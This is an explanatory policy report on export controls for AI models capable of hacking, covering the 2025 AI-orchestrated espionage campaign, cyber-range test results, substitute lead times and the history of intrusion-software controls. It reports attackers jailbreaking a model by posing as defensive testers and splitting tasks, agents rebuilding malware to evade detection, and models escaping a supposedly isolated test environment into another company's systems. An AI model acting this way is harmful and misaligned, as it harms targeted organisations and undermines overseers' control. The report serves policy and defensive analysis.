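# Export controls and government coordination of AI systems that can hack

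## What AI-enabled hacking is and how export controls work

AI-enabled hacking is the use of artificial intelligence models to do some or all of the work of breaking into computer systems. Export controls are laws that require government permission before certain goods, software or technical information go to foreign places or people. In 2026 governments began to apply these laws to AI models that can hack. The United States restricted foreign access to two commercial models in June, and in October China proposed export limits on AI hacking technology and on the files that make up a model. Both governments acted on a judgement about what attackers gain from a model, and the United States also relied on trade rules much older than the models.

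### One intrusion, step by step

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed the first publicly reported case of a largely autonomous cyberattack at scale. Its report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), describes an operation that the company detected that September and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful. (An agent is a model that runs commands and operates other software to complete a task, rather than only answering a user.) Anthropic inferred that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work from the volume and pace of the requests, which peaked at several per second, faster than any person could have made them.

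People picked the targets, and the model then did the reconnaissance. It listed the systems each target exposed, worked out how users logged in to them and noted possible weaknesses. It did this for several targets at once and kept a separate record for each.

Reconnaissance is a search for a vulnerability, a flaw in software that an attacker can use. The attacker then needs an exploit, the code or procedure that uses the flaw. In one sequence from the campaign, the model found a server-side request forgery, a flaw that lets an attacker make a company's server send requests to places the attacker can't reach directly. The model looked up ways to exploit it, wrote the exploit and confirmed that it worked by having the target's server send back a signal. A person then read the model's report and approved the attack. The model delivered the exploit, gained a foothold and started listing internal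 services. The sequence took the model one to four hours and the person two to ten minutes.

Access to one machine is rarely of much use by itself. The attacker searches it for credentials (passwords, keys, certificates) and tries them on neighbouring systems to spread across the network, a stage called lateral movement. The attacker also tries to gain accounts with wider rights, which is called privilege escalation. Claude extracted credentials, tested which systems they opened and used the results to map the network. People reviewed what it had collected and authorised entry to the most sensitive systems.

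The last stage is exfiltration, the theft of data. In a second sequence, the model logged in to a database with stolen credentials, copied account details and password hashes (scrambled forms of the passwords), created a hidden account for later access, downloaded the results and sorted them by intelligence value. The model worked for two to six hours, while a person spent five to twenty minutes, mostly deciding what to take. The model also kept running notes so that the operators could resume after an interruption or hand a compromised network to another team.

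Anthropic is the only source for the 80 to 90 per cent figure, which is an estimate of effort. People still made the most important decisions: whether to attack, which credentials to use and what to steal. The model's output also included invented results, such as credentials that did not work and public information presented as a critical discovery. The operators therefore had to check all its results, which Anthropic regarded as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, add that outside analysts found the tools unsophisticated and largely open source. In their reading, only the orchestration and the volume were new.

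Later intrusions have gone through the same stages faster. Michael Clark of the security company Sysdig described one to Security magazine that took less than an hour. According to the company's researchers, AI drove the whole attack. The attacker exploited a flaw in a programming notebook, a tool in which analysts write and run code, and took cloud credentials from the machine running it. The attacker used those credentials to get a login key from the victim's store of secrets, used the key to enter a gateway server, and from there reached a database and copied its contents.

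### How far the practice has spread

Most attackers who used AI in 2025 used it for preparation. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, examined 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 69 per cent had used AI to develop attack tools, chiefly malware, and 65 per cent to disguise files or code. Only 54 accounts, or 6.5 per cent, had used it to move between systems inside a breached network, known as lateral movement. The sample leaves out anyone Anthropic failed to catch and anyone whose activity it could not describe in enough detail, so the percentages are a rough guide to attackers in general. The trend towards riskier activity is clearer. The share of accounts they rated medium risk or higher rose from 33 per cent in the first half of the year to 56 per cent in the second, though they say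 better detection may explain part of the rise.

By September 2026, state services, criminals and lone individuals were all using the espionage campaign's method, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). One Russian espionage group used AI at every stage against more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Its AI agents checked whether security products detected the group's malware and, if any did, rebuilt it until they no longer did. Each new detection usually slows an attacker, but here the extra work fell to the defenders. Anthropic found no use of its most capable models, Fable and Mythos, in any of these cases. The attackers used the more widely available Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, which a control limited to the most capable models would not have covered.

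Criminals have begun using AI to speed up their attacks. Google's analysts told ITPro that a financially motivated group took over an organisation's cloud systems, installed a team of attack agents there and ran a mass exploitation campaign in six hours. That September, CyberInsider reported that Google had still not seen attackers use a fully automated process to find a zero-day (a vulnerability the software's maker does not yet know about) and exploit it against a real target.

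The models had already come close to that. Woodward and Rogoyski recount that in July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had found a previously unknown vulnerability and reached the production systems of another company, Hugging Face. The models were running with reduced safeguards in a test environment that OpenAI believed it had isolated. The best models could therefore do more than attackers had yet been seen doing with them, and an export control is an attempt to delay attackers from catching up.

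### Hosted models, open weights and scaffolds

How much a government can do about a model depends on where the model runs. A hosted model, such as Claude, stays on its provider's computers, and customers use it over the internet. The provider can monitor traffic, close accounts and add safeguards (training, filters and monitoring) to stop the model from helping with harmful tasks. Attackers sometimes get around each of these measures. The 2025 espionage group got past Claude's safeguards by claiming to work for legitimate security firms and to be running defensive tests. Getting a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent is called a jailbreak, and this one worked until the group's sustained activity gave it away. Identity checks can also fail. In one of the 2026 cases Anthropic describes, criminals used an AI access key stolen from a victim to mount further attacks for about three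 weeks.

An open-weight model has no such gatekeeper. Its developer releases the weights, the learned numbers that together with the model's architecture make up the working system, and anyone with enough computing power can download and run them. A person running the model on their own machines has no account to close, and a skilled user can retrain the model to weaken its safeguards, which may already be weak. Woodward and Rogoyski report that when British and American government testers examined Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive operations.

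Either sort of model needs a scaffold to run an attack, meaning software around the model that gives it tools, memory and a working procedure. The espionage group's scaffold connected Claude to ordinary security-testing programs, with separate components for running remote commands, driving a web browser, analysing code and confirming that exploits worked. It also split the attack into small tasks that each looked legitimate by itself. Guru and colleagues found that the group had used 30 attack techniques, about as many as dozens of accounts they rated medium risk, and concluded that the scaffold distinguished the group from those accounts. Much of the same scaffolding is now free to download in public frameworks such as PentAGI. A control that covers only the model therefore leaves out part of what makes an attack work.

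### The same skill in attack and repair

Attackers and defenders find software flaws in the same way. They read the code, guess where it mishandles its input, and build a test that triggers the mistake. A working exploit also helps defenders, because it proves to a maintainer that the flaw is real and later shows whether the repair worked. This is why the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls the cyber capabilities of advanced models inherently dual-use, meaning they have harmful uses as well as civilian or defensive ones. Anthropic's own investigators, for example, used Claude to analyze the data from the espionage campaign.

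Once someone has found a flaw, an attacker needs only one machine that still has it, while the defender has to write a patch that breaks nothing else and get it installed everywhere, often across several teams with other things to do. The expert report *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026), from the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, argues that AI shortens the attacker's steps more easily than the defender's and will probably favour attackers in the near term. Over a longer period, it argues, defenders could gain the advantage because they can see their own systems in full and attackers cannot. If that is right, extra time helps defenders more than attackers, which is the best reason to want a delay. But it is also a reason for care, because a control that keeps a capable model from foreign attackers keeps it from foreign defenders too.

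### How an export control works

In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, controls dual-use exports under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The rules apply to items, which can be physical goods, software or "technology", defined legally as the information needed to develop, produce or use something. BIS's *Part 734* sets the scope of the EAR, which cover all items in the United States, items of US origin wherever they are, and some foreign-made items that contain American content or were made using American technology. The EAR exclude most published software and information, which is directly relevant to open-weight models. An item can be subject to the EAR without needing a licence.

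A licence is the government's permission for a controlled transfer, given case by case or for a class of transfers. According to BIS's *Part 732*, whether an exporter needs one depends on five facts: what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it, what the recipient will do with it, and what else the recipient does, such as financing a weapons project.

Under the list-based controls, whether an exporter needs a licence depends on the item and its destination. BIS publishes a Commerce Control List, where each entry has a technical description, a code and a reason for control, such as national security or missile technology. The exporter finds the entry that fits the item, then looks up the destination on a Country Chart. If the chart has an X for that destination and reason for control, the exporter needs a licence unless an exception applies. Items subject to the EAR that fit no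 entry fall into a residual class called EAR99.

End-use and end-user controls depend on an item's purpose and recipient, so they can cover items that are not on any control list. BIS requires a license to export any item subject to the EAR if the exporter knows that it is for military intelligence in China, Russia or certain other countries. Knowledge includes awareness that such a use is highly probable, so an exporter cannot avoid the requirement by ignoring warning signs.

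With a control list, every exporter can see in advance what needs a licence, but someone has to write a technical description that covers the dangerous items and few others. End-use controls don't need that description, but they depend on the seller knowing the customer, and a company that serves millions of people over the internet knows little about most of them.

How strict an export control is also depends on how officials review licence applications. Applicants should expect refusal under a "presumption of denial", while case-by-case review leaves the outcome open. According to the law firm Miller & Chevalier, the US administration moved some advanced AI chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review in January 2026, for exporters who met certain conditions. Those exporters still needed a licence, but it became easier to get.

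Exporting includes shipping an item out of the country, sending it electronically, and making a "deemed export", which is the release of technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. A deemed export counts as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency, so showing controlled source code to a colleague in California who was born in India and later became a Canadian citizen is an export to Canada. Boston College's guidance to staff lists demonstrations, oral briefings and site visits among the ways a deemed export can happen. Sending unclassified software across a border is not an export if it is end-to-end encrypted to the required standard, no third party gets the means to decrypt it, and nobody deliberately stores it in certain listed countries.

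These definitions fit hosted AI poorly. A release has to reveal technology or source code, but a person who queries a hosted model sees only the answer. The June 2026 Harvard Law Review essay *Is Access to Fable an Export?* therefore calls it a considerable stretch to treat that exchange as a release of the model. It also notes that BIS has classified cloud computing as a service outside the EAR.

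BIS can also restrict a single company by sending it an is-informed letter, a notice that the company now needs a licence for a named kind of transfer. BIS used one for the American restriction of June 2026. Each letter sets out the items or activities it covers, how to apply for a licence and the policy under which officials will review applications (BIS, 2024). Ignoring a letter carries the same administrative and criminal penalties as breaking any other licence requirement. A letter can also stop a shipment already on its way, since the recipient may not go further without a licence. It binds only its recipient, unlike the Entity List, a public register of foreign parties that binds everyone who deals in items under the EAR. Competitors, customers and allied governments may learn of a letter late or never. BIS can act quickly by letter because it need not first write a technical definition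 for a whole industry.

### Where a control can bite

The National Academies experts say that controlling access to leading models, limiting the distribution of models and restricting exports of critical hardware might slow the spread of offensive AI, though they doubt that any of these measures would last. A fourth option is to require a licence for hacking tools, meaning exploits, attack frameworks and the scaffolds that turn a general model into an attacker, regardless of the model involved. A government can control the transfer of model weights, but this works only until somebody publishes or steals a comparable set. If a provider hosts the model, the government can require the provider to vet or refuse foreign users. The weights stay in the country, and the provider can cut anyone off later. A government can also restrict the chips and data-centre time needed to train models and run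 agents in large numbers, but this burdens much work unrelated to hacking.

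## Deciding whether a control can buy useful time

An export control on a hacking model can delay attackers, but it is unlikely to keep the ability from them for good. Whether the delay is worth having depends on five premises:

1. Only a few suppliers have the dangerous ability.
2. The government can reach those suppliers.
3. Substitutes arrive late.
4. Defenders use the interval to fix their systems.
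5. The control costs defence less than the harm it prevents.

How well each premise holds depends on the ability and the attacker a government has in mind. Models that can break into a badly defended company network are now easy to get, while those that can break into a well-defended one are still scarce.

### Few suppliers, within a government's reach

Government tests are the best public guide to how many suppliers have a given ability. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a company network of about 20 machines. A full attack on it has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

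On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it did not plan to release generally. It was the first model to finish the range, in 3 of 10 attempts (Riegler, Schwall and colleagues, *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, 2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second within weeks, finishing in 2 of 10 attempts (Digital Watch, *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*). By late July, four publicly released closed models had finished it, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test by AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The supply of models with this ability therefore stayed small for only a few months.

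Fewer companies are known to supply models that can pass a harder test. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports results from a range with stronger security and no planted route for an attacker. The two OpenAI models broke into it in every completed run, while the company's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI has not yet tested other companies' models on this range, so OpenAI may not be the only company with models that can break into it.

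Computing power also limits the number of suppliers. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an estimate that the United States and China control about 90 per cent of the computing power used to develop and run the most advanced systems. But having two producer countries complicates export controls, because neither government has much power over the other's companies.

The US directive of June 2026 showed that a government can control a domestic supplier, but also that such control can be blunt. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from domestic ones, so it switched off both models for everyone. Even a supplier that obeys the rules can't account for every user. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reported in November that, according to Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), some attackers buy access from illegal resellers.

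### How long attackers wait for a substitute

The lead time is the time between a restricted model gaining an ability and an unrestricted one gaining it. Public dates give a rough figure for the ability to finish the range The Last Ones. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, 100 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Kimi K3 finished the range in 1 of 10 attempts. Moonshot planned to publish the weights by 27 July, 111 days after the announcement, and TechInformed confirms that it later did publish them. An ability that Anthropic had thought too dangerous for general release was therefore due to be downloadable, in a less reliable form, within four months.

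A government can use only the lead time that remains when its control takes effect. The American directive came in June, after at least 55 days of Mythos Preview's 111-day lead had passed. It covered two later models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, whose lead may have been longer. Before the directive, the only restriction on Mythos Preview was the one Anthropic had chosen.

One success in ten is a low standard for calling a model a substitute. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the 32, while the leading American models reached step 28.5. Comparing models with similar overall scores gives a longer lead time. AISI did this in July 2026 for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, giving each model five tries at each of 70 short hacking tasks. On those tasks, GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model from that June, did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February.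 On The Last Ones, it got about as far as Opus 4.5 from the previous November. AISI put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

The newest open-weight result shows no further narrowing of the gap with closed models. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that GLM-5.3, the top open-weight model on a cyber index kept by the research group Epoch AI, scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier.

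| What the comparison uses | Closed model | Open-weight model | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| First completion of The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Kimi K3, July 2026 | 100 to 111 days |
| Similar score on short tasks | Opus 4.6, February 2026 | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 4 months |
| Similar progress through The Last Ones | Opus 4.5, November 2025 | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Just under 7 months |
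| Similar score on Epoch's cyber index | Best closed models | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026. If a lag of four to seven months held, an open-weight model able to break into Zero Energy would arrive between January and April 2027. This is an extrapolation, and AISI warns that its July results do not predict whether open models will repeat the large jumps that closed models made in spring 2026. The wait could also be shorter for an attacker with money, since AISI has found elsewhere that agents score higher when they can use more computing power. AISI also thinks its tests slightly underestimate open models, because it made no special effort to get the most out of them.

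### What the gap costs an attacker

An attacker can still break in with a model that succeeds less often, but at a higher expected cost. If each attempt costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*, the attacker needs 1/*p* attempts on average, so the expected cost of one success is *c*/*p*. In the Kimi K3 assessment, the best closed models finished The Last Ones in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts, while Kimi K3 finished it in 1 of 10. If every attempt costs the same, a success with Kimi K3 costs six or seven times as much on average.

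Woodward and Rogoyski report that in March 2026 the NCSC put the cost of a full attempt at a simulated attack on a company at about £65. At that price, a success would cost an average of £650 with Kimi K3 and £93 to £108 with the best closed models. An attacker who wanted a 90 per cent chance of getting in at least once would need 22 attempts with Kimi K3, costing £1,430, or three attempts with a model that succeeds 6 times in 10, costing £195.

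These sums are only an illustration. No public model had finished the NCSC's scenario by March, so £65 was the price of an incomplete attack. The formula also assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, whatever happened in the others, and that a failure costs the attacker nothing extra. Because ten attempts are a small sample, a model that succeeds in one of them could have a true success rate from under 1 per cent to about 45 per cent (the 95 per cent confidence interval), so the real ratio could be far from six or seven.

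Equal cost per attempt is the least realistic assumption. AISI calculated that, at list prices, a long run on the range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model. A closed model that costs $85 a run and succeeds 6 times in 10 costs about $142 per success. A model that costs $1.19 a run would match that if it succeeded once in 119 attempts. DeepSeek V4-Pro may not succeed that often, since it did not get as far through the range as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was behind the best closed models. But a cheap model that succeeds occasionally could match a much better one on cost per success.

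### Abilities that more attempts do not buy

More attempts do not help if the weaker model never succeeds. AISI and CAISI also ran Kimi K3 on ExploitBench, a set of 41 tasks built by Carnegie Mellon University. Each task gives the model a known vulnerability in V8, the software that runs web programs in the Chrome browser, and requires it to build a working exploit. The benchmark tracks how far the model gets, from triggering the crash, to reading and writing memory at will, to taking over the program's flow, to running code of the attacker's choice.

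Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent overall, ahead of GLM-5.2's 24 per cent, but it reached the final stage on none of the 41 tasks. The best closed models reached it on 20 of the 41 on average. Because Kimi K3 had no successes, its cost per success, *c*/*p*, cannot be calculated. Zero successes in 41 tasks is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 7 per cent, so the best closed models probably succeed at least seven times as often, and the gap may be far larger. Closed models have since moved further ahead. OpenAI reported in September that GPT-6 Astra scored 100 per cent on the same benchmark.

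The two tests therefore support different conclusions about whether a control can buy useful time. Withholding the best closed models raises the cost of attacking a weakly defended network by hundreds of pounds. But it could keep an attacker who relies on open-weight models out of a target that requires a new browser exploit until those models improve.

That improvement may come suddenly. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026, and it failed every attempt on Zero Energy, though AISI notes that more time or different prompting might have helped. GPT-6 Astra, released two months later, succeeded in all 11 of its completed runs, and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the median successful run took 42.6 hours and cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra, compared with 15.4 hours and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra. If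 open-weight models follow the same path, a government that watches only for completed attacks may see none until a model succeeds nearly every time. Tracking partial progress, such as the number of steps completed, would give an earlier warning.

### How test networks differ from real ones

The Last Ones is a test range with no active defenders, no defensive tools and no penalty for setting off alerts. Its designers built in a route for an attack, and the model starts with access to the network. AISI and CAISI concluded only that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended systems by itself when someone directs it to and gives it initial network access.

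Zero Energy is closer to a real company but still very different from one. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that the network had automated security controls but no security team watching and responding. It was smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users. A setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended, as if an attacker already had a foothold. The results therefore provide little evidence about whether the models could get in from outside, avoid detection or stay in a live network. AISI nevertheless calls the results a lower bound on the models' abilities, because a pass shows that a model can do at least this much.

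Evasion appears to be improving more slowly than the other skills. Irregular, an AI security company, reported in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model scored 100 per cent on simulated network attacks but 52 per cent on evasion, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 51 per cent. It failed against all fully hardened targets. The NCSC had noted in March that attacks by AI models tended to be fairly easy to detect.

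An attacker who is detected may lose a foothold, a stolen password or a server, which makes failure more expensive. If each attempt costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*, and each failure costs a further *f*, the expected cost of a success is *c*/*p* + *f*(1 − *p*)/*p*. Suppose an attempt costs £65 and each failure another £1,000. A model that succeeds in one attempt out of ten fails nine times per success on average, so a success costs £9,650. A model that succeeds in six out of ten fails about 0.67 times per success, so a success costs £775, less than a twelfth as much. Restricting the best models therefore does more to protect monitored networks than unmonitored ones.

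Because of safeguards, a closed model may give an attacker less of an advantage than its scores suggest. The testers switched the safeguards off to measure the most the closed models could do. An attacker using the public versions would face refusals and monitoring, but few such obstacles with Kimi K3.

### Criminals, weaker states and states with their own models

Most criminals don't need the best models. In November 2026, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks assisted by AI. It said AI was cutting attackers' costs, largely because they could combine widely available hacking frameworks with cheap open models or illegally resold access. The attackers exploited no new weaknesses. A criminal who can choose among thousands of neglected networks has little reason to care whether a break-in costs £100 or £650. *AI’s ‘middle class’ has gotten dramatically better at hacking*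 (Johnson, 2026) found researchers increasingly worried about cheaper, more efficient models for much the same reason. A control on the most capable models would barely affect this kind of crime, although it could delay criminals who attack well-defended companies.

A state without a leading model of its own has more to gain from access to one. Its intelligence service usually wants to break into a particular ministry or company and can't switch to an easier victim. If the target is well defended, the service may need a new exploit, and Kimi K3 failed every task that required one. The service can pay for more attempts, but they won't help if the model can't produce the exploit. A control could delay such a state by several months, unless the state has skilled hackers or buys access through a reseller. This is an inference from test results that observed attacks have not yet confirmed.

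A state with its own models loses only the difference between those models and the restricted ones. For China, that difference is still substantial. The Decoder reports that CAISI's trend lines for American and Chinese models are both rising, with the Chinese models behind. But public tests can only measure models that developers have made available, and a government may have better ones. The Chinese state-sponsored group that Anthropic caught in 2025 had chosen an American hosted model, which suggests that it valued foreign access. Chinese developers have since released much stronger models. According to Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), suspected Chinese actors had reportedly used autonomous hacking tools against several government bodies in an Asian country by mid-August 2026. Booz Allen is a defence contractor and argues in the report for faster American investment in AI attack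 and defence, so it has an interest in the threat looking large. Restricting access to American models does not affect the models a state already has, though limits on chips might slow the development of its next ones.

### Whether defenders use the interval

AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as preparation time for defenders. Software makers appear to have used that time in 2026. By September, they had been issuing patches at record rates for months, and officials had not yet seen a comparable rise in attacks (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). In November, NCSC chief executive Richard Horne said that large technology companies were fixing hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update. The Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, had received more than a thousand fixes in a month (Martin,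 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

But many owners install fixes slowly, which matters because the attacks since September have used familiar weaknesses. Defenders spent some of the interval finding and repairing new flaws while old ones stayed open. Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, also argues that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can, so attacks are likely to grow as automated defences struggle to keep up.

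Six months may also be too short for defenders to do the necessary work. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) reconsidered the subject after a run of critical flaws in October. He took reports of strained emergency responders as a sign that the system was working, with more people and money going into repairs. But he also expected the number of discovered vulnerabilities to keep rising for a long time. If he is right, an open-weight model will match today's best closed models well before defenders have caught up.

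Officials may learn late that the interval has ended. When Horne spoke on 3 November, experts had not yet seen exploitation rise to match the surge in discovered flaws. Three weeks later, the NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks that had begun in September. A government relying on incident figures alone would therefore have learned of the change about two months after it started. It would get earlier signs by regularly testing open-weight models and tracking how quickly organisations install patches.

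### Weighing the cost to defence

The June directive harmed defenders immediately. Woodward and Rogoyski report that businesses and government users in allied countries lost the models without warning and had no contractual remedy. It is much harder to establish what the directive prevented. Anthropic said the trigger was a jailbreak that consisted largely of asking a model to read code and fix its flaws, which is also ordinary defensive work. The company said the flaws were fairly simple and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, but if it was right, the restriction denied attackers very little in that instance.

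Substitutes help defenders too. Hugging Face used open-weight models to fend off the July intrusion by OpenAI's models, according to The Decoder. A defender who loses access to a restricted model can often fall back on a weaker one, so the control does less harm to defenders. Attackers can do the same, which also reduces the control's benefit.

Suppose a control prevents harm worth *h* a month and causes defenders losses worth *d* a month. Over a lead time of *T* months, the net gain is *T*(*h* − *d*), plus the lasting value of repairs that defenders make only because of the delay. If *d* is larger than *h*, a longer lead time makes matters worse unless those repairs make up for the losses. A control that also cuts off the people doing the repairs increases *d* and reduces the value of the repairs. Nobody has good figures for *h* or *d*, but a government would have to estimate every term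 in this formula before it could defend a restriction.

It also gives a reason to end a control. Once an unrestricted model can do the same work at a similar price, *h* falls towards zero, while defenders still bear *d*. For breaking into weakly defended networks, that point was close by the end of July 2026. For well-defended ones, it could come in early 2027. A government that restricts a model should therefore set a review date well before the expected lead time runs out, and test the best open-weight models before it renews the control.

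## Controlling hacking tools without stopping security research

The wording of an export control largely determines how much it hinders defenders. Since 2013, governments have been trying to write one that covers hacking software without restricting the researchers who look for flaws to fix them. The United States had a similar problem in the 1990s, when it tried to keep strong encryption from foreigners.

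### The encryption controls of the 1990s

During the Cold War, the US State Department added encryption to its Munitions List, which also includes tanks and submarines. According to an interview on the podcast Darknet Diaries, this hardly mattered to the public at first, because few people outside the military needed strong encryption. That changed when shops began taking card payments over the internet. Netscape, which made an early web browser, had to release a version with 128-bit keys for the United States and a weaker one with 40-bit keys for foreigners. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, few enough for a well-equipped attacker to try them all, while a 128-bit key has 2^88 times as many. The browser was a free download, and as the technical publisher Packt recounts, Netscape could not keep the stronger version inside the country.

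The control also faced a lawsuit from a graduate student, a junior lawyer and a new digital rights group, as Richman (2026) recalls in *Privacy's Defenders Podcast*. By 2000, the United States had dropped most of its limits on commercial encryption, though it still lists some encryption products as dual-use items. Those entries later made it possible to get around the controls on hacking tools.

### What the 2013 entry covers

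The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of 42 states that agree by consensus on common lists of military and dual-use items. Members then write the lists into their own law, as the EU does through the European Commission's *List of Dual-Use Items* (2025). In 2011, after the Arab Spring, news reports revealed that Western companies were selling surveillance tools to governments accused of serious abuses. In 2013, the group added an entry on "intrusion software". *Export Controls and Spyware* (Bromley and Maletta, 2025), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), traces the controls that followed these reports.

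Software must meet two conditions to count as intrusion software. First, its maker must have "specially designed or modified" it to avoid detection by monitoring tools, such as antivirus programs, or to defeat a device's "protective countermeasures". One such countermeasure is sandboxing, which confines a program so that a fault in it can't affect the rest of the machine. Second, the software must extract or alter data, or divert a program from its normal course to run instructions supplied from outside. Many working browser exploits would meet both conditions. The definition excludes debuggers and reverse-engineering tools, which researchers use to examine how programs work.

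The list covers systems, equipment and software specially designed to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software, but not the intrusion software itself. With spyware, for example, it covers the console an operator uses to infect phones and collect messages, but not the program that ends up on a victim's phone. A traveller therefore doesn't need a licence under this entry to take an infected laptop abroad.

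The entry also covered technology for developing intrusion software. This part caused most of the trouble, because a good explanation of a flaw can count as such technology.

### The American proposal of 2015

On 20 May 2015, BIS published a draft rule to adopt the entry. It "broke with tradition" by first asking industry what the effect would be, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *U.S. Department of Commerce Implements New Export Controls*. It received almost 300 comments. According to BIS's later summary of the main objections in the Federal Register, *Information Security Controls* (2021), many commenters thought the entries too broad and technically inaccurate, expected a heavy licensing burden on legitimate business, and feared that the control on technology could cripple security research.

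Suppose a researcher in Texas finds a flaw in a router made by a German company. To convince the company, she explains how to get past the router's protections and attaches an exploit. Her explanation is information for developing intrusion software, so under the draft she could have needed a licence to send it. She could also have needed one to discuss the flaw with a foreign colleague in her own office, which is a deemed export. The flaw would have stayed unfixed while she waited. Bromley and Maletta add that companies and researchers were worried about penetration testing, in which a tester attacks a network with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. Like attackers, penetration testers need software that builds and delivers exploits.

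The United States decided that it could not solve these problems by amending its own draft, and went back to Wassenaar in 2016 and 2017 to renegotiate. The group published three changes in December 2017:

- It narrowed the entries for hardware and software by using the term "command and control", to focus them on tools that attackers can use maliciously.
- It excluded technology that people exchange for "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response".
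- It excluded products limited to basic software updates and upgrades.

Vulnerability disclosure means reporting a vulnerability to the people responsible for fixing it or coordinating the fix, or analysing it with them, in order to resolve it. Cyber incident response means giving the people responsible for dealing with an incident the information they need. Both definitions depend on who receives the information and why, so the same technical explanation can be exempt when a researcher sends it to a software maker but controlled when she sells it to a broker.

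The new notes only partly fixed the problem. Bromley and Maletta point out that the notes did not explicitly exclude penetration-testing tools or exploits, and they see signs that some governments use the entry to regulate advanced versions of both. Exporters therefore can't assume that two countries with the same text on their lists will apply it the same way.

### License Exception ACE

BIS adopted the revised entry in October 2021, eight years after Wassenaar first agreed it. The rule took effect in March 2022, and BIS amended it that May. It pairs the new controls with a licence exception called Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE). BIS's *License Exceptions* defines a licence exception as an authorisation to export, under stated conditions, items that would otherwise need a licence.

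The current text of *Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE)* is in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations. ACE allows exports of "cybersecurity items" to most destinations, but not to certain countries or recipients, or for certain uses. It relies on BIS's country groups. Group D covers countries that raise particular concerns, with D:1 for national security and D:5 for arms embargoes. China is in both. Groups E:1 and E:2 contain the countries under the tightest restrictions, such as Iran and Cuba.

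For a penetration-testing tool that falls under the intrusion-software entry, the rules work out as follows.

| Recipient | Countries outside groups D and E | D:2, D:3 or D:4 only | D:1 or D:5 | E:1 or E:2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank, insurer or civilian hospital | ACE available | ACE available | ACE available | ACE unavailable |
| Other private company | ACE available | ACE available | Generally unavailable | ACE unavailable |
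| Government agency | ACE available | Generally unavailable | Generally unavailable | ACE unavailable |

Where ACE is unavailable, the exporter must find another exception or apply for a licence. Whatever the destination country, ACE does not cover an export if the exporter knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the item against an information system without permission from the system's owner, operator or administrator. This condition distinguishes testers from intruders better than any technical description, because both may run the same program with the same settings.

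### Three transfers under the current rule

An American researcher who sends a software maker in China a proof of concept, a small exploit that demonstrates a flaw, needs no licence under the EAR's intrusion software entries, even if the Chinese state owns the company. If she has already published the exploit, it is generally outside the EAR. If she hasn't, it may count as intrusion software, but the entries don't control intrusion software itself. Her explanation of how the exploit works may count as controlled technology, but a note to the technology entry excludes technology exchanged for vulnerability disclosure, and BIS confirmed in the Federal Register that the exclusion applies to every type of end user.

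The exemption covers technology, not software, so it would not let the researcher send a state-owned maker the controlled software she used to build the exploit. It also might not cover the same explanation if she sent it to another researcher in China who had no part in fixing the flaw. BIS can ask her for information to check that she has complied. By exempting disclosure to any maker, BIS accepted some risk that a hostile government will learn of a flaw before a patch exists. The alternative was to leave makers in those countries unaware of flaws in products that people elsewhere also use.

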